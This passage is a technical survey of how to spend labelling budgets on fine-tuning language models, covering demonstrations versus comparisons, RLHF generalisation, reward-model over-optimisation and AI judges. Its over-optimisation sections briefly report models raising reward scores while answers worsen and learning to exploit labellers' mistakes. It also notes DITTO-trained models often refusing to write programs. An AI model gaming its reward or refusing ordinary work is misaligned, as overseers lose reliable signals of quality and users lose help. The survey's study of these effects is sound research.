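The first $7,800 only brought the model back to where it had started. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small set can damage an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Wang and colleagues saw a similar dip when they fine-tuned Qwen models on demonstrations for the same task. They suspect that Reddit summaries differ greatly from the text Qwen was trained on.

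### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Small budgets are common when a model has to learn one person's style, because one person will not label thousands of items. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method for this case called DITTO. It turns a few demonstrations into many comparisons:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
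2. Have the model write several answers to each of the same instructions.
3. Treat the person's own answer as better than all of the model's answers, and the model's later answers as better than its earlier ones.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, and repeat from step 2.

If the model writes ten answers per instruction, four demonstrations yield 40 pairs in the first round without any further work from the person.

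In one experiment, 16 people each supplied four demonstration emails, which they could produce by editing GPT-4 drafts. They then compared emails on new subjects without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with prompts the participants had written and refined won 46.9%.

To test demonstrations against comparisons, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers. When the original model, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, wrote the pairs, training on all 500 did not bring it close to the researcher's style. Neither answer in a pair sounded like the researcher, so choosing the better one could not teach the model that style. When a version already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations wrote the pairs, matching DITTO still took more than 500 comparisons.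 Even at one minute each, 500 comparisons take over eight hours, while most people could write four emails in about an hour.

Shaikh and colleagues call this test preliminary. It involved one person, an author of the paper, and each result is based on 20 pairs of answers. The models also lost some general ability after DITTO training and often refused to write programs.

The result fits the finding that demonstrations work better than comparisons on small budgets, but it doesn't favor supervised fine-tuning, because DITTO is a form of preference training. It needs no human comparisons because it treats the person's own answer as better than the model's. That assumption is reasonable for personal style, but it fails once a model writes better answers than the people who supply the demonstrations.

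### Meta's choice for Llama 2

Meta faced that situation with a much larger budget. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, said he had millions of dollars to spend on human data and little published guidance on how to spend it. He first planned to buy about 100,000 more demonstrations and a small number of comparisons, mostly because other developers were collecting them.

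A few weeks into the project, the team compared the model's answers with the ones annotators had written for the same prompts, and the model's were usually better. Scialom first suspected that the annotators were bad at the job, but after looking at the answers he decided that the model was simply good. More demonstrations would have trained the model to copy answers that were usually worse than its own, so he came to favour comparisons.

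Scialom gives doctors as an example. A model that imitates them will copy their occasional bad diagnoses, but a doctor who compares two diagnoses will usually reject the bad one.

When the hosts asked how much of the improvement came from each kind of training, he answered "100% to RLHF". That can't be literally true, since he also says that Llama 2 needed about 10,000 demonstrations before RLHF could begin. He doesn't say how much Meta spent on each kind of data, and the team did not train a second model on the 100,000 demonstrations it had considered. His account is still useful because any developer can compare a model's answers with newly written demonstrations and stop buying demonstrations once the model's answers are usually better.

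Scialom had expected code to be an exception, because a program either works or doesn't. But comparisons generally gave better results for code too, and he adds that they cost less. When both answers were very bad, Meta suggested having the annotator correct the better one, which turns the comparison into a demonstration.

### A decision rule

These results suggest the following order of spending:

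1. Measure how well the model already does the task. If it does fairly well, a small dataset may make it worse.
2. If the budget buys fewer than about 1,000 items, spend all of it on demonstrations.
3. If it buys more, start with about 1,000 demonstrations. Fine-tune the model and read a sample of its answers. Buy more demonstrations if the answers have the wrong form or are nearly all bad.
4. Spend the rest on comparisons of the fine-tuned model's answers, in batches, and retrain the model after each batch.
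5. Where both answers in a pair are bad, pay the labeller to correct one of them.

The rule doesn't apply if a comparison costs much more than a demonstration. In that case, most of the money should go to demonstrations throughout.

The figure of 1,000 comes from small models that learned one task at a time, and a general assistant needs more. InstructGPT started from almost 13,000 prompts with written answers, and Llama 2 from about 10,000 demonstrations. The third step matters more than the exact number because it depends on what the model can already do.

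### A budget of $10,000

Suppose a developer training a model to summarise short texts has $10,000 for labelling and pays labellers $20 an hour, which buys 500 hours of work. At the speeds measured in the book project, a demonstration costs $2.17 and a comparison $0.77.

| Plan | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 4,615 | 0 |
| A quarter of the items as demonstrations | 2,239 | 6,716 |
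| A quarter of the money on demonstrations | 1,154 | 9,783 |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 13,043 |

The two middle plans are easy to confuse. A demonstration costs 2.8 times as much as a comparison, so when a quarter of the items are demonstrations, they take up almost half of the budget.

Under the rule, the developer first spends $2,500 on 1,154 demonstrations and fine-tunes the model. If the summaries are clear and some of them are good, the developer spends the remaining $7,500 on 9,783 comparisons, perhaps in three batches of about 3,260. If most summaries are still bad, the developer can buy up to about 1,100 more demonstrations first, which leads to the second plan. Either plan is reasonable, given how many splits Wang and colleagues found to be near-optimal. Computing adds little to the total, since one training run on all 10,937 items would cost about $3 at their highest estimate of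 $0.0003 per example.

These sums leave out the cost of recruiting, training and checking the labellers. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per comparison, the same $7,500 would buy only 5,769.

With $1,000 instead of $10,000, the developer could buy 461 demonstrations and should stop there, after checking that they improve the model at all.

If the task needs specialists at $100 an hour, $10,000 buys 923 demonstrations at the same speeds, and under the same rule it is again better to buy only demonstrations. The exception is work that lower-paid labellers can judge reliably. Half the money would then buy 461 specialist demonstrations, and the other half 6,521 comparisons by labellers at $20 an hour. Before choosing that plan, the developer should have specialists repeat a few hundred of the labellers' judgements to see how often they agree.

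## How preference-trained models behave on new tasks, instructions and people

Users mostly send a finished model requests that no labeller has seen, so the value of a labelling budget also depends on how well the training generalises. For preference training to generalise, the reward model has to score answers sensibly even when they differ from those in its training data, the language model has to behave well on instructions it wasn't trained on, and people who supplied no labels have to want roughly what the labellers wanted.

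### Labellers who supplied no training data

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether people who had not helped train InstructGPT also preferred its answers. Labellers who had produced no training data chose them over GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did.

The team tested reward models in a similar way. It split its labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and used it to predict the choices of the fifth, leaving out a different group each time. The reward models predicted 69.6% of new labellers' choices (±0.9 points), against 72.4% for labellers in their training data (±0.4). Guessing would get 50%, so the reward models kept about 88% of their advantage over guessing. Two training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, only 3 points more often than the reward models agreed with new labellers.

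However, the new labellers were not very different from the others, since they all came from the same suppliers and did the same job. Ouyang and colleagues call the test preliminary and say that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about the right behaviour. Other groups of judges may well differ more. In the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, for example, the judges' preference for answers that agreed with the user ranged from clear to almost absent.

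### Code, other languages and whole books

InstructGPT's training data was nearly all in English and contained very little code. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could still summarise code and answer questions about it, and that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. The tests were qualitative, so they show that such transfer happens but not how often. They also do not show what the human comparisons contributed, because instruction tuning without preference training also carries over to many held-out tasks.

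The team had more systematic evidence from prompts that customers of the original GPT-3 had designed for a model that continues text. Labellers' judgements of the answers hardly differed overall from those for prompts written for InstructGPT, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on the GPT-3 prompts.

Preference training also lowered scores on HellaSwag, French-to-English translation and two reading comprehension tests before the team mixed GPT-3's original training text back in. A developer who tests a model only on the requests that labellers see would miss such losses.

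Wu and colleagues found that training a model on a small part of their book-summarising procedure carried over to the rest. Labellers at first worked only on the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, and then also on the summary that combined them. A model trained on this data could already summarise entire books, handling later chapters and the higher levels of the procedure.

The higher levels are a demanding test because their input changes during training. After each round, the model writes different summaries of the passages, so the next level up receives text unlike anything in the training data. More training on passages usually improved the ratings of the summaries one level up as well. But the task and format are the same at every level, so this is transfer to new and longer material, not to a new kind of task. The model had also learned from both demonstrations and comparisons.

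### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

A controlled test has to give supervised and preference-trained models the same unfamiliar inputs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did this with three versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

- a model with supervised fine-tuning only
- the same model after RLHF
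- the supervised model with best-of-16 sampling, in which it writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one

For summarisation, the researchers trained models on Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project, and tested them on news articles. For instruction following, they used existing models trained on human comparisons and tested them on two new sets of instructions. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answer beat a reference answer.

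| Test inputs | How unfamiliar | Order, best first | Loss compared with familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Familiar | Best of 16, RLHF, supervised | |
| News articles | New subject and style | Best of 16, RLHF, supervised | About the same for all three |
| Instructions made in the same way as the training set | Familiar | RLHF, best of 16, supervised | |
| Instructions from several public collections | Somewhat new | RLHF, best of 16, supervised | About the same for all three |
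| Instructions with several steps | Very new | RLHF, best of 16, supervised | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every set of inputs, but a model can do better on new inputs without generalizing better. If one model's win rate falls from 60% to 45% on new inputs and another's falls from 40% to 25%, the first is better on both sets, but both lose 15 points. Judged by the drop in win rate, RLHF had a clear advantage only on the instructions with several steps. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate against the supervised model was also about 3.5 points higher on the public collections than on the familiar instructions, a small gain.

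The reward model carried over well to news articles. It predicted 75.8% of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles. People agree less about news summaries, which makes their choices harder to predict, so the lower figure may not mean that the reward model judged them less well. Results from best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 summaries written by the supervised model, support this. Performance fell by the same amount on news with this method as with the supervised model alone, and it should have fallen more if the reward model had made worse choices.

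This experiment is the most direct evidence on the claim that preference training carries over better, and it partly supports that claim. But it did not hold the budget constant, because the RLHF model started from the supervised model and was then also trained with comparisons. Kirk and colleagues therefore did not test whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have worked as well on unfamiliar inputs.

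### Less varied answers

The gain came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues had the models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of a single post differed. RLHF's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's on two measures, one that counts distinct words and phrases and one that compares meanings. A third measure, which checks how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

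They then took one summary of each post and measured the variety across posts. RLHF again scored lower on the first two measures, but by much less. Some of this similarity comes from a stylistic habit that appears whatever the input, which researchers call mode collapse. An example is the opening in the book project that used a name followed by "reflects". The reward model's scoring can't fully explain the loss of variety across posts, because best-of-16 sampling also used a reward model and its summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's, or more so.

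When Kirk and colleagues raised the strength of the RLHF penalty, β, from its low setting of 0.05, the model's summaries of each post became both worse and less varied. The formula for the ideal RLHF model implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, so actual training evidently does not behave like the formula.

The team saw no meaningful difference in how varied the instruction-following models' outputs were, but its measures suit short texts better than long answers. Preference training may not be the only cause of uniform answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished texts, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

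Less variety does little harm when a user wants one good summary, but it matters more for brainstorming and fiction. It can also make later comparisons less useful, because a labeller has little basis for preferring one of two nearly identical answers.

### Evidence from rewards that a program checks

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised training. The study used a program to check each answer rather than human comparisons, so its results bear only indirectly on RLHF.

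In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a 2, a 4, a 6 and a king, for example, the training rule allows 10 + 6 + 4 × 2, but the test rule needs a solution such as 13 × 2 − 6 + 4. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It was trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

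The team started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through some supervised fine-tuning. They trained one copy on more demonstrations and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each.

| Test with the new rule | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text, problems solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
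| Cards shown in a picture, problems solved | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rule in all four cases. The 1.3% score in navigation is far below what guessing among a few directions would give, so the model must nearly always have answered in a form the new rule did not allow, probably by still giving compass directions. Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, though by only 3 to 3.5 points in the card game.

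Two details limit what we can conclude from this. The supervised model practised only one rule, so it may have learned to ignore the instruction, as the Sokoban models did before researchers varied their prompts. The reinforcement learning runs also gave the model the program's feedback and let it try again. With the same amount of computing, the score under the new rule rose by 0.48 points with one checking step and by 5.99 points with ten. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

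Reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised stage. Without it, the base model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not extract an answer from, and every run failed. Too much supervised fine-tuning on one rule did damage that reinforcement learning could not undo. Both results agree with the earlier advice to start with some demonstrations and then stop.

### Better demonstrations and better use of them

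Later work suggests that the weakness comes partly from how developers choose and use demonstrations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, cites earlier results in which supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning. It proposes filtering the training data to close the remaining gap on unfamiliar inputs.

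Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, keep all the demonstrations but give more weight to the tokens that depend on the instruction. For each token, they calculate

share = log [p(token with the instruction) ÷ p(token without it)] ÷ −log p(token without it)

where both probabilities also take the earlier tokens of the answer into account. Take the demonstration "It is Jupiter", and suppose that "Jupiter" has a probability of 0.5 with the question and 0.001 without it. The share is 0.90, so the question explains most of what made the word surprising. If "is" has a probability of 0.80 with the question and 0.78 without it, its share is only 0.10. The method sets a negative share to zero. A token with a higher share then has more influence on training, though the weight also depends on how probable the model currently finds the token.

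On mathematics and programming, this method beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with especially large gains on difficult tests, and Gu and colleagues report that it compares well with reinforcement learning. It resembles the Task-Specificity Score, which rates whole examples instead of tokens. If the result holds on other tasks, some of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning comes from supervised fine-tuning treating every token of a demonstration as equally important.

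### What changes inside the models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, examined the models' internals to find the cause. They trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics data, one with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's worked solutions and the other with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning again rewarded correct final answers and used no human preferences. They tested both copies on mathematics and on general questions. The table gives three of the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

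| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both methods greatly improved performance in mathematics, but they differed widely on CommonsenseQA, where scores fell 47.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.5 points after reinforcement learning. In this model, reinforcement learning did more to preserve existing abilities than to extend them to new subjects.

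The team compared the models' internal activity by training a separate network to describe it using a shared set of features, or recurring patterns of activity. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many new features and suppressed some of the original model's. Reinforcement learning added few and kept most of the original ones.

The team then identified 16 features in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to control success on the general questions. They tested these features on questions that the model trained with reinforcement learning got right and the original model got wrong. Switching the features off in the trained model made it fail 20% to 44% of the questions, and turning them up in the original made it answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. But because of how the questions were chosen, any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's, and on multiple-choice questions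 some wrong answers will become right by chance. The features probably matter, but these figures overstate how much.

Like this kind of reinforcement learning, RLHF trains the model on its own answers, so it may preserve existing abilities in the same way. But a reward model's scores become less reliable after the trained model's style changes, whereas a program can still check the final answer to a mathematics problem.

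### When higher scores mean worse answers

Over-optimisation is training that raises the reward model's score while the answers get worse. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, which would take too many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

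The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. Let the distance d be the square root of the KL divergence between the language model and its starting point. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β, which is not the penalty in the RLHF objective, describes the decline. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

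The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The table shows an example that uses this formula, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

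In this example, picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking the highest-scoring of four. Gao and colleagues chose the real formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Quality can fall only if the scores become misleading for the kinds of answers the model now produces. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and continues to do so when the answers have become far too long. Random errors in the scores cannot explain the fall. If half the variation in scores is noise, and both quality and noise follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, though by less than the difference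 in scores.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted choices hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

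The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model did not improve answers at any given distance. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping sooner, although the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. Fresh comparisons should help more. If a developer divides the same distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. The team did not test this prediction, but it is a reason to collect comparisons in batches.

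The gold model makes these experiments cleaner than real projects. Its judgements were perfectly consistent, and they could not be wrong because they defined quality. When people supply the labels, a model can also learn to exploit the labellers' mistakes, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

### How far more comparisons extend the limit

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

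√(the smaller of log M and K)

When K is smaller than log M, the model has not moved far enough to use what the reward model has learned. Once K exceeds log M, moving further cannot help and may do harm. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with little data should keep the model close to its starting point.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and measured the peak gain on 128 new prompts. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when they added enough noise that about a third of the labels favoured the worse answer.

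Under this rule, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 88% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but at $0.77 per comparison it costs $69,300 instead of $6,930. The experiment added prompts and comparisons together, so it does not show the effect of adding comparisons on the same prompts. It also used no human labels and no reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model.

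Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove an upper bound on the generalisation error for new prompts of a familiar kind. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the training data covers those features well. An entirely new kind of request may well break the second assumption.

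### DPO on new inputs

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare answers from models trained with DPO and similar methods against those in the dataset. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fit the models' win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline in win rates, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models that stayed closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

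This is plausible, since the DPO loss does not directly control how much probability goes to answers outside the training pairs.

RLHF can also train on prompts that nobody has labelled, which should help it on new instructions, but there is little direct evidence, and it does not clearly favour RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, where DPO did better than PPO when GPT-4 judged the summaries. That test covered only one change of subject, and Kirk and colleagues did not include DPO in their broader comparison. A developer choosing between RLHF and DPO has little reason to expect either to generalise better, and should test both on requests that differ from the training data.

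## Comparisons and demonstrations produced by models instead of people

Human comparisons are cheaper than human demonstrations mainly because they take less paid time. A language model can now write the answer, judge it, or do both, so the developer pays for tokens instead of hours of human work. Either kind of data then costs very little, which changes the argument for collecting comparisons.

### What a model charges to write and to judge

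Providers usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's prices in 2023 to estimate the cost of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. The prompt was 830 tokens long on average, at $0.03 per 1,000, and the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, at $0.06 per 1,000. Each comparison was run twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, so

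2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 = $0.057

They round this to $0.06, against their estimate of $0.67 for a person. Reading makes up 87% of the AI price.

For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare answers to 10,000 instructions, or about $300 per 1,000. Simulated judgements from language models cost $6 per 1,000. The researchers estimated that a whole experiment cost $70 with simulated feedback and $3,150 with human feedback, 45 times as much.

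Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison from GPT-4o, at February 2025 prices. The table compares these prices with the cost of human labour at $20 an hour and the speeds measured in the book project.

| Who does the work | 10,000 demonstrations | 10,000 comparisons | Ratio | Saved by comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $21,700 | $7,700 | 2.8:1 | $14,000 |
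| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $23 | $11 | 2.1:1 | $12 |

The price ratio between comparisons and demonstrations is similar for people and GPT-4o, although the people summarised fiction and GPT-4o worked on school mathematics. But choosing the cheaper kind saves only $12 with GPT-4o, compared with $14,000 with people. A developer using model-written data can ignore the difference in price and choose whichever kind trains the better model.

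When models replace people, comparisons may also become more expensive than demonstrations. Sharma, Keh and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, explaining that the judge has to read the instruction and both answers. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, reading two answers cost as much as writing one of the same length. Guidelines for the judge and a second pass with the answers in the opposite order made the comparison more expensive still.

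Even a strong model's labels cost less than a cent each. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a cost of $7.90 per 1,000 texts labelled by Fable 5.1, a large commercial model, and $0.03 per 1,000 for Jev, a model built for such decisions. Both figures are for single labels, not comparisons.

### Demonstrations written by a model

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed how few human examples a model needs to produce its own instruction data. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one example, and GPT-3 did the rest:

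1. The model reads eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two of its own, and writes new ones.
2. It decides whether each new instruction is a classification task.
3. It writes an input and an answer. For classification, it picks the answer first and then writes an input to fit. Otherwise, an instruction about detecting grammatical errors mostly produced correct sentences.
4. A program discards malformed examples, instructions too similar to existing ones, and tasks about things like images that the model can't process.
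5. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the process repeats.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a sensible task, but only 58% of the answers were correct.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on held-out tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, where the prompt gave a definition of the task but no worked examples. An early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. Before it was tuned, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point, so much of the gain probably came from learning the form of an answer.

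Correct answers mattered too. When Wang and colleagues kept the instructions but had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, the model trained on the new answers did 10% better in human evaluation. With GPT-3's own answers, the model almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work worst for uncommon requests, since the model that writes the data has seen few of them.

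Later projects dealt with the wrong answers in two ways. Alpaca used the same procedure to generate instructions but took its answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used human-written web documents as the answers. Their model wrote an instruction that each document would answer, then selected the best pairs for training. On the Alpaca leaderboard, the LLaMA model tuned this way for two rounds beat every other LLaMA-based model that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

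### Comparisons made by a model

An AI judge can express doubt as well as a choice. Lee and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 model explain which of two answers was better, then read off the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2". Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average, 70%, becomes the label, and the reward model's loss is

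loss = −0.7 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.3 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 70% preference.

They then trained models on AI comparisons and on human ones, and had people evaluate the results.

| | AI comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
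| Replies judged harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| People's choices between summaries that the reward model predicted | 74.2% | 79.3% |

In a direct comparison, each of the two summarisation models won half the time. The reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting people's choices, but the language model trained with it was just as good. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement.

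Dubois and colleagues wanted cheap judges for a different purpose: finding out which training method works best before paying for human data. GPT-4 with one prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, but its choices were too consistent to imitate theirs, and it gave different results for over-optimisation, for instance, than human judges did. The team therefore built 13 simulated annotators from several models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random.

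Training the same methods on simulated and on human comparisons produced two rankings of the methods with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. So a judge that often disagrees with people about single pairs can still identify the better method, because many of its errors average out.

### Imitating a strong model or learning from its judgements

If a strong model's answers and judgements both cost almost nothing, a developer has to decide which to train on. Sharma and colleagues compared the two options with several families of base models on instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

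The usual method at the time was to fine-tune on GPT-3.5's answers and then apply DPO to comparisons by GPT-4. The version tested used a tenth of the instructions for fine-tuning and the rest for DPO. For most base models, this improved the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions, with no comparisons, did as well or better. When the fine-tuning stage also used GPT-4's answers, adding its comparisons helped little or not at all. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

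Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weaker model to write the demonstrations than to judge the comparisons. The evaluation should have favoured preference training, because the same model made the comparisons and judged the results.

The team illustrates one possible cause with a simulation of 100 answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher works better than learning from 500,000 perfectly judged pairs of the student's answers, because those pairs contain hardly any very good answers. Preference training could work better than imitation if the student sometimes produced answers above the teacher's level.

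Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human data. People who write answers at scale may lack the incentive or the knowledge to write detailed ones, yet prefer detailed answers when they see them. Their comparisons can then favor better answers than their demonstrations contain. GPT-4 has less of this problem because it readily writes the long answers it rates highly. The difference in quality between human comparisons and human demonstrations is therefore a reason to buy comparisons from people, in addition to the difference in price.

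### Checking with code and scoring with a rubric

Some comparisons need no judge at all. If an instruction asks for an answer without commas, a developer can sample several answers, run a short program on each, and pair one that passes with one that fails. When the model satisfies the constraint with probability q, the chance that k answers include at least one of each kind is

1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

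When q is 0.1, generating two answers gives a usable pair 18% of the time, and generating eight gives one 57% of the time. The only expense is generating the answers, but the pairs can favour useless answers, as the rewards did when Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model only to satisfy constraints.

A rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, covers qualities that code can't measure. Lee and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the better summary with one that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage and asked the judge to reason before choosing. Agreement with people's choices rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but people preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time. The experiment changed the criteria and the reasoning together, so it doesn't show how much the criteria contributed.

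A judge can also score one answer at a time. In a further experiment, the judge gave a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward was based on the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Because the judge scores each new answer during training, there is no reward model to become outdated. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time, and to those of a model trained through a reward model, with a judge of the same size, 60% of the time.

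With a rubric, an expert writes grading criteria once instead of judging each answer. Suppose a specialist paid $100 an hour spends 30 minutes writing a rubric for one difficult question. That costs $50, far more than a comparison, but a model can then apply the rubric to 1,000 answers, which brings the human cost down to $0.05 per answer. The saving is real only if the model can tell whether an answer meets each criterion.

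### The errors AI judges add

| Error | What the judge favours | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The answer in a certain place, such as the first | Judge both orders and average |
| Length | The longer answer, even if it is less clear or accurate | Balance the lengths in the data |
| Self-preference | Answers by the same model | Use judges from other model families |
| Bandwagon | The view that most people are said to hold | Leave others' opinions out of the prompt |

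Self-preference is a particular concern when one model writes the answers, judges them and evaluates the result. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that this bias can directly undermine an evaluation's validity. Invented references and rich formatting, however, sway both people and AI judges, according to earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

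Newer judges are much less sensitive to position and length, at least on standard tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on a common benchmark and found a length bias below 0.011 in each, where 0 means no bias. According to the paper, results may differ on other tasks and rubrics. Accuracy on hard pairs varied far more. Kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. If guessing is right half the time, those values correspond to about 65%, 80% and 94% correct.

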